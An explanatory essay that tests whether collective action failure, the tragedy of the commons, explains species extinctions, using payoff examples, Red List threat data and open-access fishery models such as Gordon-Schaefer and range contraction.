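# Collective Action Failure as an Explanation of Species Extinction

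## What the explanation claims and how to test it

A collective action failure occurs when the members of a group, each acting in their own interest, reach an outcome that is worse for all of them than one they could have reached together. The best-known kind is the tragedy of the commons, in which people who share a resource use it up, although they would all have been better off if they had all used less. Economists and environmental scientists have applied the idea to overgrazed land, polluted air, overfished seas and the loss of species. *What Is Common Property?* (2009) lists extinction, fuelwood shortages and wasteful oil drilling among the many problems that people have used the phrase "tragedy of the commons" to explain.

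According to the collective action explanation, a hunter keeps the whole value of the animal he kills, while everyone who hunts the species shares the loss of that animal's future offspring. Hunters therefore kill more animals than they would if they decided together, and the species dies out. Some extinctions may well have happened this way, but a species can also die out when one or more of these steps is missing.

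### Lloyd's common and Hardin's herdsman

The example of the shared pasture goes back to William Forster Lloyd, an Oxford economist who lectured in 1833 on the checks to population growth. In a passage quoted in the British magazine The Land, Lloyd asked why the cattle on a common were "so puny and stunted" and the ground so bare compared with the enclosed fields beside it. His answer was that a farmer gains nothing by putting more cattle into his own full field, because they eat grass that his other cattle would have eaten. On a common, the added cattle mostly eat grass that other people's cattle would have eaten. Both kinds of pasture have what Lloyd called a "point of saturation", at which a prudent man stops adding animals, but he stops later on a common. Lloyd's argument therefore implies thin cattle and worn ground, but not the end of grazing.

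Wolloch (2018), in *Before the Tragedy of the Commons*, describes Lloyd's cattle example as a simile in a discussion of child labour and the condition of the working class. According to *The Banality of the Commons*, the belief that people overuse what they own in common was familiar by Lloyd's time, and writers were already applying it to overpopulation.

The American biologist Garrett Hardin gave the argument its name and modern form in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). He imagined a pasture open to all. For centuries, war, poaching and disease may keep people and animals below the land's carrying capacity, the number it can feed indefinitely. Once peace removes those checks, each herdsman asks what he would gain from one more animal. He would receive all the proceeds from selling it, a gain of nearly +1, but would share the harm from overgrazing with the other herdsmen, so his own loss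 would be only a fraction of −1. Every herdsman therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined.

Hardin also used the pasture as an analogy. His main subject was human population. He thought that freedom to have children would ruin a finite world, and he called for "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", meaning limits that a majority accepts and enforces on everyone. He mentioned wild animals only briefly, writing that seafaring nations still believe in the freedom of the seas and in inexhaustible oceans, and so "bring species after species of fish and whales closer to extinction". He did not work through the case of any species that had died out.

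### Ten herders and one more animal each

A tragedy of the commons requires the group to lose more than the owner gains. Hardin's numbers, taken literally, do not meet this condition, because the owner gains 1 and the group loses a total of 1.

Suppose ten herders share a pasture and each may add one animal. Each added animal is worth 1 to its owner but uses up grazing worth 1.5, a loss all ten share equally at 0.15 each. If only one herder adds an animal, that herder gains 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. If all ten do, each gains 1 but loses 10 × 0.15 = 1.5, ending up 0.5 worse off than if nobody had added one.

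| Other herders who add an animal | Result for a herder who adds one | Result for a herder who holds back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +0.85 | 0 |
| 5 | +0.10 | −0.75 |
| 9 | −0.50 | −1.35 |

In every row the herder is 0.85 better off if he adds the animal. This is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players. The name comes from a story about two prisoners whom the police question separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get shorter sentences if they both keep silent than if they both confess. A single conscientious herder does not help much, because in the last row he ends up at −1.35, the worst result in the table, and the pasture still carries nine extra animals.

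More generally, if *b* is the owner's gain from an extra animal, *c* is the total harm it does to the group and *n* is the number of herders, the trap exists when *c*/*n* < *b* < *c*. Each herder then gains by adding an animal because his share of the harm is less than *b*, but the group loses because the total harm is greater than *b*. This can happen with only two herders, since each would bear 0.75 of the harm and the one who added the animal would still gain 0.25. If the total harm were only 0.8, however, every added animal would leave the group richer, even while the grass grew thinner. A thinner pasture or a smaller stock of fish is therefore not by itself evidence that anyone has failed to cooperate.

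The cost *c* also changes with the state of the resource. Hardin argued that a plainsman 150 years before him could kill an American bison, eat only the tongue and leave the rest without being wasteful in any important sense. When Hardin wrote, only a few thousand bison were left, and he said the same act would appal people.

The herders in the table choose only once, but real herders meet again next season, and this can change the result. Suppose that they face the same choice every year, and that all ten hold back until one of them adds an animal, after which all of them add one every year. The first herder to add an animal gains 0.85 that year and loses 0.5 in every later year. He ends up worse off if he values income a year from now at more than about 63 per cent of the same income today, as a herder who expects to stay probably does. The arrangement works only if the others notice the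 extra animal, newcomers stay out, and no last season is in sight. Hunters of a species that is nearly gone may be able to foresee a last season.

Talk alone does not change the payoffs in the table, since a herder who has promised to hold back still gains 0.85 by cheating. Talk matters when it leads to a measure that changes them, such as a fine. Any fine above 0.85 per extra animal makes holding back the better choice, and all ten herders have reason to vote for it because it leaves them at 0 instead of −0.5. Hardin's mutual coercion is an arrangement of this kind. He did not expect goodwill to have the same effect. In his later Econlib encyclopedia entry, *Tragedy of the Commons*, he described how one selfish user gains an advantage, and some of the restrained users then see that they are losing out and start grabbing too.

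Others think this too gloomy. *Making the Commons Work*, a collection of case studies, criticizes the "arid reasoning" by which theorists conclude from the prisoner's dilemma that lasting voluntary cooperation is impossible. Distillations' *A Tragedy with No End* (2024), a history of the debate, includes at least one good example in the optimists' favor. Groundwater users on the Los Angeles coast were pumping at three times the sustainable rate. In the 1940s they formed an association, shared information and cut back, and by the 1980s the basin was no longer critically overdrawn. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom began her career with this case and later found many groups that had sustained a shared resource under their own rules.

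### Open access and common property

A resource exposes its users to the herders' problem when it is rival and not excludable. Economists call this a common-pool resource. A resource is rival if one person's take leaves less for the others. Two boats, for example, cannot land the same fish. It is excludable if someone can keep other people away from it at a reasonable cost. Animals that roam or swim across boundaries are usually common-pool resources.

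The same pasture could be under open access or common property, depending on the rules for using it. Under open access, anyone may harvest and no rule limits how much they take. Under common property, a defined group owns the resource, can exclude outsiders and sets rules for its members.

Hardin described open access and called it a commons. Seven years later, Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop (1975), in *"Common Property" as a Concept in Natural Resources Policy*, criticized economists in general for this usage. They wrote that common property is not "everybody's property" and that applying the term to the unowned fish of the high seas is a self-contradiction. Villagers on real European commons opened and closed the grazing season on fixed dates, and let a member graze stock only if he had enough feed of his own to keep them at night and outside the season. Where these rules did not prevent overgrazing,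 the villagers set quotas, for example 1 horse, 2 cows, 10 hogs and 6 geese. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop denied that overgrazing was a cause of the enclosure of Britain's commons, and they counted 1.5 million acres of common land remaining in England and Wales, most of it still grazed.

Later critics repeat the charge. *The real 'tragedy of the commons'*, from the British rural research institute CCRI, points out that all of Hardin's examples were open-access regimes. Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello (2019), in *Retrospectives*, add that he confused a scarce resource with the way people govern it. Vaccaro and Beltran (2019), in *What Do We Mean by "the Commons?"*, find that scholars across several disciplines also use "commons", "open access" and "common property" almost interchangeably. Hardin later said he should have called his essay "The Tragedy of the Unmanaged Commons".

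Researchers also disagree about the cause. Hardin blamed individual freedom and a growing population in a finite world. Karpoff (2021), in *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'*, blames rights of use that exclude nobody, and notes that competition between as few as two fishers can waste much of a fishery's value. The herders' arithmetic supports Karpoff on this point, since the trap arises with only two herders.

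The open-access objection is correct, but it weakens Hardin's general claim about commons more than it weakens the argument about extinction. The fish and whales of the high seas had no owner, so his starting point was accurate for them. *The "Commons" Discourse on Marine Fisheries Resources* recounts that economists had been urging governments to replace open access at sea with limited entry before Hardin wrote. The objection does rule out concluding that people were bound to destroy a species just because many of them used it. For each species, one has to find out whether the users could keep others away and whether any rule limited what they took.

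### Depletion, collapse and extinction

Hardin's herdsmen rush towards "ruin", which could mean depletion, collapse or extinction. Depletion means that a stock has fallen below the size at which it grows by the most each year. Collapse means that only a small remnant is left. Extinction is the death of the last individual. According to Distillations, the total weight of cod off Newfoundland fell by 93 per cent between 1962 and 1992. That collapse put some 30,000 people out of work, but the Atlantic cod still exists.

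The herder example shows that users will take more than is good for them jointly, but it does not establish that they will continue until extinction, because the payoffs change as the stock shrinks. Hardin assumes that the herdsman gains +1 from each additional animal however bare the ground has become, so the herdsman adds cattle without limit. But a cow on bare ground starves and sells for very little. Lloyd allowed for this with his point of saturation, which Hardin left out.

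Hunting and fishing also have a saturation point. Here the species corresponds to the grass in Hardin's pasture, and the boats and hunters to the cattle. As fish become scarce, each one takes more time and fuel to find. In 1954 the economist H. Scott Gordon modelled how fishers keep entering an open fishery until the catch only just covers its cost. Whether they reach that point before catching the last fish depends on prices, costs and biology. J. H. Dales, an early economist to cite Hardin, gave the expected outcome as overuse, congestion, premature depletion or extinction, "depending on the particular characteristics of the case", in a 1975 passage that Frischmann and colleagues quote.

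The failure can also occur without any physical loss. In Karpoff's example, two fishers spend money racing each other to the best spot or to market. This can use up the fishery's value while the fish remain plentiful.

### The four tests

The explanation must pass four tests to account for a given extinction. The *cause test* is whether harvesting wiped out the species. Habitat loss, introduced predators, disease and changes in climate can also cause extinction, and if one of these did, the hunters' incentives don't explain it, however heavy the hunting was. Where several causes worked together, the test is whether the species would have survived without the harvest. People who clear a forest may also be in a collective action failure, but that failure involves different gains and losses and needs its own argument.

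If harvesting was the cause, the *incentive test* is whether it remained profitable down to the last animals. If it stopped being profitable while some were still alive, open access would explain the collapse but not the final extinction. Hunters who were after another species may have shot the remaining animals when they came across them, or the survivors may have been too scattered to find mates.

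The *single-owner test* sets *n* to 1 and is used to check whether one owner, or all the harvesters under a binding agreement, would have kept the stock and left the harvesters better off. The economist Anthony Scott proposed in 1955 that a single owner with the right to exclude others would solve the fishery's problem, because such an owner bears the whole cost of overfishing. But if the animals breed slowly enough, the owner may earn more by selling them all and banking the money. In that case extinction served the harvesters' joint interest, though it may have been a terrible loss to everyone else, including people not yet born. Rivalry among the harvesters at most sped it up.

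A given case may fail this test. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop report that some villages in parts of western Germany and Switzerland divided their common forests into private woodlots. Most of the woodlots were too small for efficient forestry and deteriorated until governments stepped in, while forests that stayed in common became some of the best managed. This shows that private ownership can be bad for a resource, but it does not settle what a single owner of a whale stock would do, because the forests were split among many small owners.

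The *knowledge test* is whether the users could see the danger. The herders' dilemma applies to people who know, or could know, that they are doing harm and who carry on because any animal they spare will go to a rival. In a 1919 report that Karpoff quotes, two United States government biologists described this situation in Alaska's salmon fishery. Competitors would gladly can any fish that a canner spared for spawning, so even a far-sighted canner could not protect his own interests. By contrast, the Canadian Ministry of Agriculture declared in 1885, according to Distillations, that fishing could not exhaust the cod or even noticeably reduce their numbers. Fishers who believe that are making a mistake rather than facing a dilemma, and a single owner with the same belief could have made it too. The herders' incentives may still have been present in a case that fails only this test, so the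 failure weakens the explanation without refuting it. It does mean that a better count of the animals might have changed what people did, which it would not in a true prisoner's dilemma.

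## Did harvesting cause the extinction?

Harvesting was probably not the main cause of most recorded extinctions. The broadest evidence comes from *Unpacking the extinction crisis*, in which Saban and Wiens (2025) analysed 912 plant and animal species that died out in the past 500 years. They compared these losses with the condition of about 163,000 living and extinct species on the Red List, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) database that rates how close species are to extinction and lists what threatens them. They dated each extinction mainly by the last sighting of the species, as Butler (2025) explains in *What a new analysis of extinction data tells us*. These dates are approximate because a few individuals may survive unseen for years.

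Nearly two thirds of the 912 species lived only on islands, Mongabay reports, and almost a quarter of those were Hawaiian. The usual cause on islands was an invasive species, one that people brought in from elsewhere and that then spread. Rats, pigs and goats ate or displaced plants and animals that had evolved without them. On continents, habitat loss did the most damage, and three quarters of the species lost there had lived in fresh water. *Global patterns and drivers of extinction risk in island endemic terrestrial vertebrates* reports that 3.12 per cent of the land vertebrates found only on islands have died out since 1500, compared with 0.30 per cent of other land vertebrates.

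Overexploitation, which means taking animals or plants faster than they can replace themselves, accounts for a fairly small share of the 912 extinctions. Anthony (2025), in *Extinctions and Optimism*, reports that Saban and Wiens attribute more than two thirds of the extinctions to habitat loss and invasive species. If each extinction is counted under only one cause, overexploitation, pollution, disease and climate change together account for less than a third.

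Harvesting of some kind played a part in roughly one in five recorded extinctions, based on a rough comparison of two counts from the Red List. *Trading species to extinction* (Hinsley, Willis and colleagues, 2023) found 200 species and subspecies, either extinct or surviving only in captivity or cultivation, for which assessors had listed "biological resource use" as a threat, a heading that covers hunting, fishing, plant collecting and logging. *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated* (Wiens and Saban, 2025) counted 989 species in the same two categories in a 2024 version of the list. The one-in-five figure includes species that loggers or fishers killed by accident, and it leaves out any for which the assessors did not know the cause.

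The extinction record is also incomplete. Lehmann writes in *Are We Really on the Brink of a Sixth Mass Extinction?* that some biologists complain the Red List covers nearly all birds and mammals but only a tiny fraction of invertebrates. Researchers can partly check this for snails, which leave shells. Studies of shell collections cited in *Extinction accounts* suggest at least twice as many probable mollusc extinctions as the Red List contains. A complete record would probably make harvesting look less important, because few people hunt small snails and beetles. Hinsley and colleagues found only one report of trade causing the global extinction of an invertebrate species, a Chilean stag beetle, and collectors may since have found it again.

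### What threatens species now

Saban and Wiens found that a group's past losses are a poor guide to its current risk. Most extinct species lived on islands and were wiped out by invasive species, while most threatened species live on the mainland and are losing their habitat. Extinctions from overharvesting and invasive species have become less common over time, and those from habitat loss more common. The loss of whole genera, groups of closely related species, has slowed over the past century. Wiens and Saban suggest this is because conservationists have saved some birds and mammals, and because many of the most vulnerable groups had already died out. Those earlier losses probably also help to explain the change in causes, because they left fewer species, such as flightless birds, for rats and other invaders to wipe out.

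In *The greatest threats to species*, Hogue and Breon (2022) measured present threats by counting every threat that the Red List gives for 20,784 threatened species. They then read the assessors' reasoning for a random sample of 2,155 to identify the main threat to each species.

| Threat | Share of species it affects | Share for which it is the main threat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Habitat destruction | 88.3% | 71.3% |
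| Overexploitation | 26.6% | 7.4% |
| Invasive species, diseases and genes | 25.0% | 6.8% |
| Pollution | 18.2% | 4.7% |
| Climate change and weather | 16.8% | 1.8% |

Overexploitation ranks second in both columns, affecting 26.6 per cent of the species but posing the chief threat to only 7.4 per cent. People can therefore make harvesting look more or less important by quoting just one of these figures, even if they cite the paper correctly. The lower figure is the safer guide for the cause test, although it is too strict for species that would survive if the harvest alone stopped.

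Other studies rank the threats differently. Our World in Data's *Threats to wildlife* summarizes work by Sean Maxwell and colleagues, who put overexploitation first among threats to 8,688 threatened and near-threatened species. They sampled only species from fully assessed groups, which favours well-studied animals. Rankings also depend on definitions. Hogue and Breon count a tree that loggers cut down as overexploited, but a bird that lived in the tree as a victim of habitat destruction. A study that put both under "resource use" would attribute far more cases to harvesting.

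The ranking also depends on whether one counts species or populations. *Halting predicted vertebrate declines requires tackling multiple drivers of biodiversity loss* tracks 3,129 populations of 1,281 vertebrate species, in which exploitation ranks slightly above habitat loss, at 30.6 per cent to 27.2 per cent. *How many species in the United States warrant consideration* puts over-utilization at 7 per cent and habitat destruction at 92 per cent among 2,204 species that may need legal protection in the United States, most of them plants. The collective action explanation is therefore more likely to hold for vertebrates that people eat or sell than for species in general.

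### Extinctions linked to the wildlife trade

Hinsley and colleagues searched the Red List and articles published between 1960 and 2021, and found reports linking trade to the loss of 511 species and subspecies. Of these, 294 were extinct worldwide, 25 were extinct in the wild and 192 had disappeared only from particular places.

But 200 of the 319 in the first two groups were cichlids, small fish of the African great lakes. The reports attribute their loss mainly to predators such as the Nile perch. People introduced this large fish for commercial fishing, but overfishing by rival fishers did not cause the cichlids' extinction. Some researchers question how much of the damage the perch did, and some of the cichlids may have reappeared. The remaining 119 cases include better candidates for the collective action explanation, such as the sea mink, which trappers took for its fur, and the great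 auk, a flightless seabird that people killed for several products and for museum specimens.

The sources also disagree about individual species. Only 18 of the reported extinctions appeared both in the articles and in the Red List assessments that mentioned trade. One article attributes the extinction of the huia, a New Zealand bird, to hunting for scientific specimens, while the Red List attributes it to habitat loss, "possibly along with hunting". Hinsley and colleagues counted a case if either source attributed the extinction to trade, and they say they often could not determine how much trade had contributed. Another 389 articles linked trade to extinction without giving details of any case.

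The review may undercount because it leaves out species that people hunted only for their own use. Families hunting for food can compete for the same animals just as commercial hunters do.

### Few recorded extinctions at sea

Harvesting matters most in the sea. Science News' *1 million species are under threat* describes a 2019 global assessment that named overexploitation as the top human threat to marine life and found that fishers were taking about a third of fish stocks at unsustainable rates. Yet fishing has depleted many stocks without, as far as anyone knows, wiping them out, and Saban and Wiens found few marine extinctions.

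Sharks and rays may be an exception. Hinsley and colleagues cite reports that three species are probably extinct because of overfishing: the Red Sea torpedo, the Java stingaree and the lost shark. They also list 13 local extinctions in this group, including the loss of two species of sawfish, large rays with a long, toothed snout, from Guinea-Bissau in West Africa. Both sawfishes still live elsewhere. Because a species can disappear from one coast after another without being counted as extinct, extinction statistics are a poor measure of the effects of fishing.

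Marine extinctions are also easier to overlook than bird extinctions, so the true number is probably higher than the known number. Even so, heavy fishing with few known extinctions is what one would expect if fishing often becomes unprofitable before the last animals are gone.

### When several causes act together

It is often hard to identify a single cause of an extinction. *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* states that this is rarely possible even for birds, whose extinctions are unusually well documented. One cause can also lead to another. Clearing a forest may kill its animals directly, but it may also give hunters access to the survivors or help an invasive species establish itself (Sodhi 2009).

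Suppose a forest population can replace up to 200 animals a year and hunters take 150. The population holds steady. Then farmers clear half the forest, and the remaining animals can replace only 100. If hunters go on taking 150, the population loses at least 50 a year until none are left. It would have survived if either the hunters had stopped or the farmers had left the forest alone. Hunting and clearing were each necessary for the extinction, so each could be held responsible for all of it, and the shares would add up to 200 per cent. Ecologists call threats synergistic when they do more harm together than the sum of what each would do alone.

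Researchers need a convention to make the threats' shares add up to 100%. Hogue and Breon gave a threat one point if it was clearly the main one and half a point if two were equally important, and they put species with more than two main threats in a separate category. This rule would give hunting half a point for the forest animals, although harvesting fully passes the cause test because the animals would have survived without it. If the farmers had cleared the whole forest, the animals would have died out even without hunting, so harvesting would fail the test even if hunters had shot most of them.

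The overexploitation shares above therefore don't measure how many species pass the cause test. The share that pass could be higher than the share whose main threat was overexploitation, because hunting can decide whether a species goes extinct even when another threat is larger. It should not be much higher than the share that harvesting affected at all, which was about a fifth of recorded extinctions.

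### Cleared forests and careless ports

Habitat loss and invasive species can also result from collective action failures, but the incentives differ from those on Hardin's pasture.

A hypothetical landowner can earn 100 by clearing a hillside where the last members of a bird species live. A thousand people would each give 0.15 to keep the bird, so its survival is worth 150 to them together. The owner, who is one of them, compares 100 with his own 0.15 and clears the land. Like the herdsman, he takes the whole gain and bears little of the loss. But he has no rivals for the trees. If he waits a year, they are still his, whereas a hunter who spares an animal may lose it to the next hunter.

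An agreement among the people doing the damage would not help here either. The ten herders in the earlier example harm one another, so all ten gain from a rule that stops them. Ten landowners who agreed not to clear would each give up almost 100 to save a bird worth 0.15 to each of them. They are better off clearing, so they have no collective action failure to solve among themselves. The failure is among the thousand people who want the bird. If each paid 0.11, they could offer the owner 110 and everyone would come out ahead, but each would rather let the other 999 pay. The hillside already has a single owner, so single ownership, which might save a fishery, doesn't solve this problem.

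Some habitat loss does resemble the overgrazing of a shared pasture. Where settlers gain title to unowned forest by clearing it, anyone who waits may lose the land to someone who clears it first. And if farmers depend on the same wild bees to pollinate their crops, each farmer who clears a meadow where many of the bees live harms his neighbours, who can harm him in the same way.

Preventing an accidental invasion depends on the least careful participant. Suppose ships reach an island from ten ports, and inspecting cargo for rats costs each port 1. Keeping the island free of rats is worth 3 to each port, but rats will get in if any port fails to inspect. If the other nine inspect, the tenth does best to inspect too, because it ends up with 3 − 1 = 2 instead of 0. If even one of the others doesn't, inspecting wastes 1. A herder, by contrast, gains 0.85 by adding an animal whatever the others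 do. A promise to cooperate therefore means little among herders, but it can be enough among ports if each trusts all the others to keep it.

The arrangement breaks down if one port values the rat-free island at only 0.5. That port will not pay 1 to inspect, and its neglect makes the other nine inspections useless. The nine then have good reason to pay it to inspect. If each gives it 0.06, it receives 0.54, which more than covers its loss of 0.5 from inspecting, and each of the nine still keeps 1.94. Real inspections are less reliable than this example assumes. The sailors who carried rats to remote islands centuries ago may also have had no idea what the animals would do there, in which case the cause was ignorance rather than a failure to cooperate.

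Once a predator is breeding, human restraint no longer protects the prey. Hunters may give up when their quarry becomes too scarce to pay for the trip, but rats can live on other food while they finish off a rare bird. Somebody has to remove the rats, and Mongabay reports that conservationists have done so on many islands. In the African lakes, restraint could even do harm, because fishers who agreed to catch fewer Nile perch might protect their future catches but would leave more perch to eat the remaining cichlids.

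## Does harvesting stay profitable down to the last animals?

Animals usually cost more to catch as they become rare. The standard economic model of an open fishery shows how strongly this rising cost limits hunting and fishing for profit. Economists and ecologists have since changed the model's assumptions to find out when rising costs fail to limit the harvest.

### A fishery that anyone can join

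H. Scott Gordon's 1954 model grew out of his 1951 survey of the fisheries of Prince Edward Island, which Parent, Mouysset and colleagues (2024) describe in *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*. Landings had not risen for years, although there were many more fishermen and traps. Gordon built the model to explain the fishermen's low incomes, and it contained little biology. In 1957 the American biologist Milner Schaefer combined it with an equation for the growth of a fish population, and economists now call the result the Gordon-Schaefer model.

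The biological half describes a stock of *N* fish in waters that can support at most *K*. Without fishing, the stock grows each year by

*rN*(1 − *N*/*K*).

Here *r* is the intrinsic growth rate, the yearly proportional growth of a small, uncrowded population. If *r* is 0.2 and *K* is 100,000, a stock of 1,000 fish adds 198 in a year, close to 20 per cent. A stock of 50,000 adds 5,000, the maximum, and a full stock of 100,000 adds none.

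Fishing removes *qEN* fish a year, where *q* is the share of the stock that one boat catches in a year, *E* is the number of boats, and *N* is the number of fish in the stock. If *q* is 0.0001, a boat catches 10 fish a year from the full stock of 100,000 but only 1 when 10,000 are left. In this example, each fish sells for a price *p* of 1,000, and each boat costs *c* = 2,000 a year, including what its owner could have earned in another job.

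Anyone may fish, so new boats arrive while a boat earns more than it costs, and boats leave when it earns less. A boat earns *pqN*. The fleet therefore stops changing when *pqN* = *c*, which happens at

*N* = *c*/(*pq*) = 2,000/(1,000 × 0.0001) = 20,000 fish.

This is the open-access equilibrium. The stock stays at 20,000 only if the boats catch as many fish as the stock adds, which takes *r*(1 − *N*/*K*)/*q* = 1,600 boats. *The Dynamics of an Open Access Fishery* (Bjørndal and Conrad, 1987) gives the same two formulas.

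If the owners could agree on a fleet size, they would pick the one that earns the largest annual profit. That fleet would keep the stock at 60,000 fish, halfway between *K* and the open-access level.

| | Open access | Largest yearly profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boats | 1,600 | 800 |
| Fish in the sea | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Yearly catch | 3,200 | 4,800 |
| Revenue | 3.2 million | 4.8 million |
| Cost | 3.2 million | 1.6 million |
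| Profit | 0 | 3.2 million |

Half as many boats would catch 50 per cent more fish. If all 1,600 owners shared the profit, each would be 2,000 a year better off, including those who stayed ashore. No owner can get this money by leaving on his own, because another boat would take his place. This is a collective action failure, but 20,000 fish are still alive.

They are safe because of what it costs to find them. Catching one fish costs *c*/(*qN*), which is 200 when the stock is full, 1,000 at the open-access equilibrium, 10,000 when 2,000 fish are left and 1 million when 20 are left. A tenfold rise in the price would lower the equilibrium stock to 2,000, and no finite price would lower it to zero. The model predicts waste and depletion. To get extinction out of it, one has to change something. (The model also ignores how owners weigh later income against income now, which affects the stock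 they would choose to keep.)

### When the price keeps up with the cost

The Gordon-Schaefer model assumes that the price never changes and that a boat's catch falls in step with the stock. Burgess, Costello and colleagues (2017), in *Range contraction enables harvesting to extinction*, drop both assumptions. They use two numbers:

- Price flexibility, *f*, is the percentage by which the price rises when the amount reaching the market falls by 1 per cent.
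- Catch flexibility, *β*, is the percentage by which a boat's catch falls when the stock falls by 1 per cent.

The original model is the case in which *f* is 0 and *β* is 1.

If the two flexibilities are constant and *Y* is the total yearly catch, the price is *ρY*^(−*f*), where the constant *ρ* reflects how much buyers want the fish. A boat catches *qN*^*β*, so the cost per fish is *c*/(*qN*^*β*). If the price exceeds this cost when the fleet catches just as many fish as the stock adds, more boats will come and the stock will shrink. Extinction is possible when this condition still holds as the stock approaches zero.

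A very small stock adds *rN* fish a year, so *Y* = *rN*. Putting this into the price and dividing by the cost gives

price/cost = (*ρq*/*c*) × *r*^(−*f*) × *N*^(*β* − *f*).

Whether harvesting stays profitable as *N* falls depends on the last exponent. If *β* is larger than *f*, the ratio falls towards zero with *N*, and fishers give up. If *f* is larger than *β*, the ratio grows without limit as *N* falls, and the last fish is the most profitable. If *f* = *β*, the stock size drops out of the formula, and extinction is possible only if the remaining constant, *ρqr*^(−*f*)/*c*, is greater than 1.

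The table shows what happens when *f* is 0.22 and a small stock declines by another 90 per cent. The catch that holds the stock steady also falls by 90 per cent, so in every row the price rises to 10^0.22, or about 1.7, times its old level.

| Catch flexibility, *β* | Cost per fish, as a multiple of the old cost | Price/cost ratio, as a multiple of the old ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 6.3 | 0.26 |
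| 0.56 | 3.6 | 0.46 |
| 0.22 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

With a *β* of 0.8, fishing would have to be very profitable at the start to continue through such a decline. With a *β* of 0.1, fishing becomes more attractive as the fish disappear, even though the price less than doubles.

A species can survive even if *f* is greater than *β*. At moderate stock sizes the cost may still exceed the price, so boats leave and the stock recovers, but at very small sizes the price exceeds the cost. The species is in danger only if something pushes the stock below a tipping point between these sizes. In other fisheries the price exceeds the cost at every stock size, so open access can end only in extinction.

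Substitutes keep *f* low. If diners cannot tell one fish from another, the price of the rarer one cannot rise much, and Burgess and colleagues find that a perfect substitute tends to rule out this kind of extinction. But buyers who switch put more pressure on the substitute, so it protects the first species well only if it can withstand the extra fishing. In *On the Economics of Extinction and Mass Extinctions*, Taylor and Weder (2023) model a group of species, such as sharks, in which demand concentrates on whichever ones remain. Fishers then deplete one species after another while the total catch holds up, which can hide the damage.

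### Animals that crowd together

A boat's catch can stay high as a stock shrinks because the surviving fish crowd together. Suppose the 100,000 fish in the example live in 100 square kilometres of sea, at 1,000 per square kilometre. If 90 per cent of them disappear and the rest stay spread out, a boat finds 100 per square kilometre and catches a tenth as much as before. If the remaining 10,000 gather in 12.6 square kilometres, it finds about 790 per square kilometre and catches nearly four fifths as much as before, which corresponds to a *β* of 0.1.

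Burgess and colleagues call this range contraction. Fish that travel in schools may contract their range to keep the schools at their usual size, and other animals retreat to the best patches of habitat. People can cause the same effect by destroying the rest of the habitat. If the range shrinks proportionally faster than the population, *β* is negative, and the animals become cheaper to catch as their numbers fall. Schooling and herding, which biologists regard as defences against predators, may therefore make it easier for people to exterminate a species.

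Most fisheries do not seem to meet the condition for extinction. Burgess and colleagues collected 96 published estimates of price flexibility for aquatic products, with a median of 0.22. For the price that boats receive, which matters most here, the median of 46 estimates was only 0.12. The median catch flexibility of 39 aquatic populations was 0.56. These are mostly different populations, since very few have estimates of both, but the gap between the medians is wide.

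Some populations are exceptions. Fourteen of the 39 had a *β* below 0.5, including five of the six populations of small fish that live in open water. Burgess and colleagues also compared changes in range and abundance in 142 harvested marine populations. Most ranges hardly changed, but the ranges of Atlantic and Pacific bluefin tuna shrank faster than their numbers. Boats could in theory fish these tunas to extinction at a constant price if nobody stopped them.

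The risk may be greater on land. In 10 of 18 harvested populations, all but one of them mammals, the range shrank by more than half a per cent for each 1 per cent fall in numbers. The ranges of the Bengal tiger and the Asian elephant shrank faster than their numbers. The sample is small and mostly from the Western Ghats mountains of India, and farmers and builders may have caused much of the contraction. Where they did, a species could fail the cause test even if poaching it was still profitable.

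The condition concerns the last animals, but researchers usually estimate flexibilities from stocks with many animals left. Bjørndal and Conrad point out that boats with good electronic equipment may catch as much as ever from a schooling species until only a few schools remain. The cost of finding a school could then rise quickly, in which case a low *β* from earlier years would exaggerate the danger. New technology increases the danger by raising *q*. In the example fishery, doubling the boats' ability to find fish would halve the open-access stock to 10,000.

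### Many collapses, few extinctions

In 2017, Le Pape and colleagues replied to Burgess and colleagues that overfishing often causes fish populations to collapse but rarely drives them extinct. The collapses are well documented. *Marine Fish Population Collapses* (Hutchings and Reynolds, 2004) examined more than 230 populations and found that the number of breeding fish had fallen by a median of 83 per cent from its known historic level.

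Many species fluctuate naturally, so fishing is not the only cause of such declines. Pew's *Fishing Amplifies Forage Fish Collapses* (2015) summarizes a study of forage fish, the small species that larger animals eat. Twenty-seven stocks had at some time fallen to a quarter or less of their average total weight, and fishing had been 50 to 200 per cent heavier than average around the time of the collapse. The researchers also ran 1,000 simulations in which 55 stocks fluctuated at random as strongly and as often as the real ones. According to *Fishing amplifies forage fish collapses* (2015), a news report on the study, collapses were more common in the real stocks than in 97 per cent of the simulations, and forage fish eventually rebound.

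Burgess, Fredston-Hermann and colleagues (2017), in *Reply to Le Pape et al*, answered that management is the key to preventing marine extinctions. This is a fair point, since governments have closed many fisheries after a collapse, and if a fishing ban saves a species, its survival does not show that it would have survived open access. But government protection also makes the theory harder to test, because it often covers the species that best fit the condition for extinction, such as bluefin tuna.

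Local extinctions, like those of the sawfishes in Guinea-Bissau, are more common. Dulvy and Kindsvater (2017), in *The Future Species of Anthropocene Seas*, cite a survey of 133 marine populations that had disappeared locally or regionally, 28 of them sawfishes, skates and angel sharks. The smalltooth sawfish now occupies less than 5 per cent of its former range.

### Buyers who want what is rare

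Some buyers want an animal because it is rare. The Royal Society for the Protection of Birds estimates that collectors target the eggs of up to 30 of Britain's most vulnerable species (Gross 2006, *A Human Taste for Rarity Spells Disaster for Endangered Species*). An egg collector who already has the common eggs may pay more for a rare one because few other people have it.

Courchamp, Angulo and colleagues (2006), in *Rarity Value and Species Extinction*, added this preference to a standard fishery model. Hunting makes a species rarer, rarity raises its price, and the higher price makes more hunting profitable. They call this the anthropogenic Allee effect, after the biological Allee effect, in which growth per individual falls when a population becomes small. The effect requires the price to rise steeply. If the cost of catching an animal doubles whenever the population halves, the price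 must at least double too. In the example fishery, a buyer would have to pay 1 million for one of the last 20 fish.

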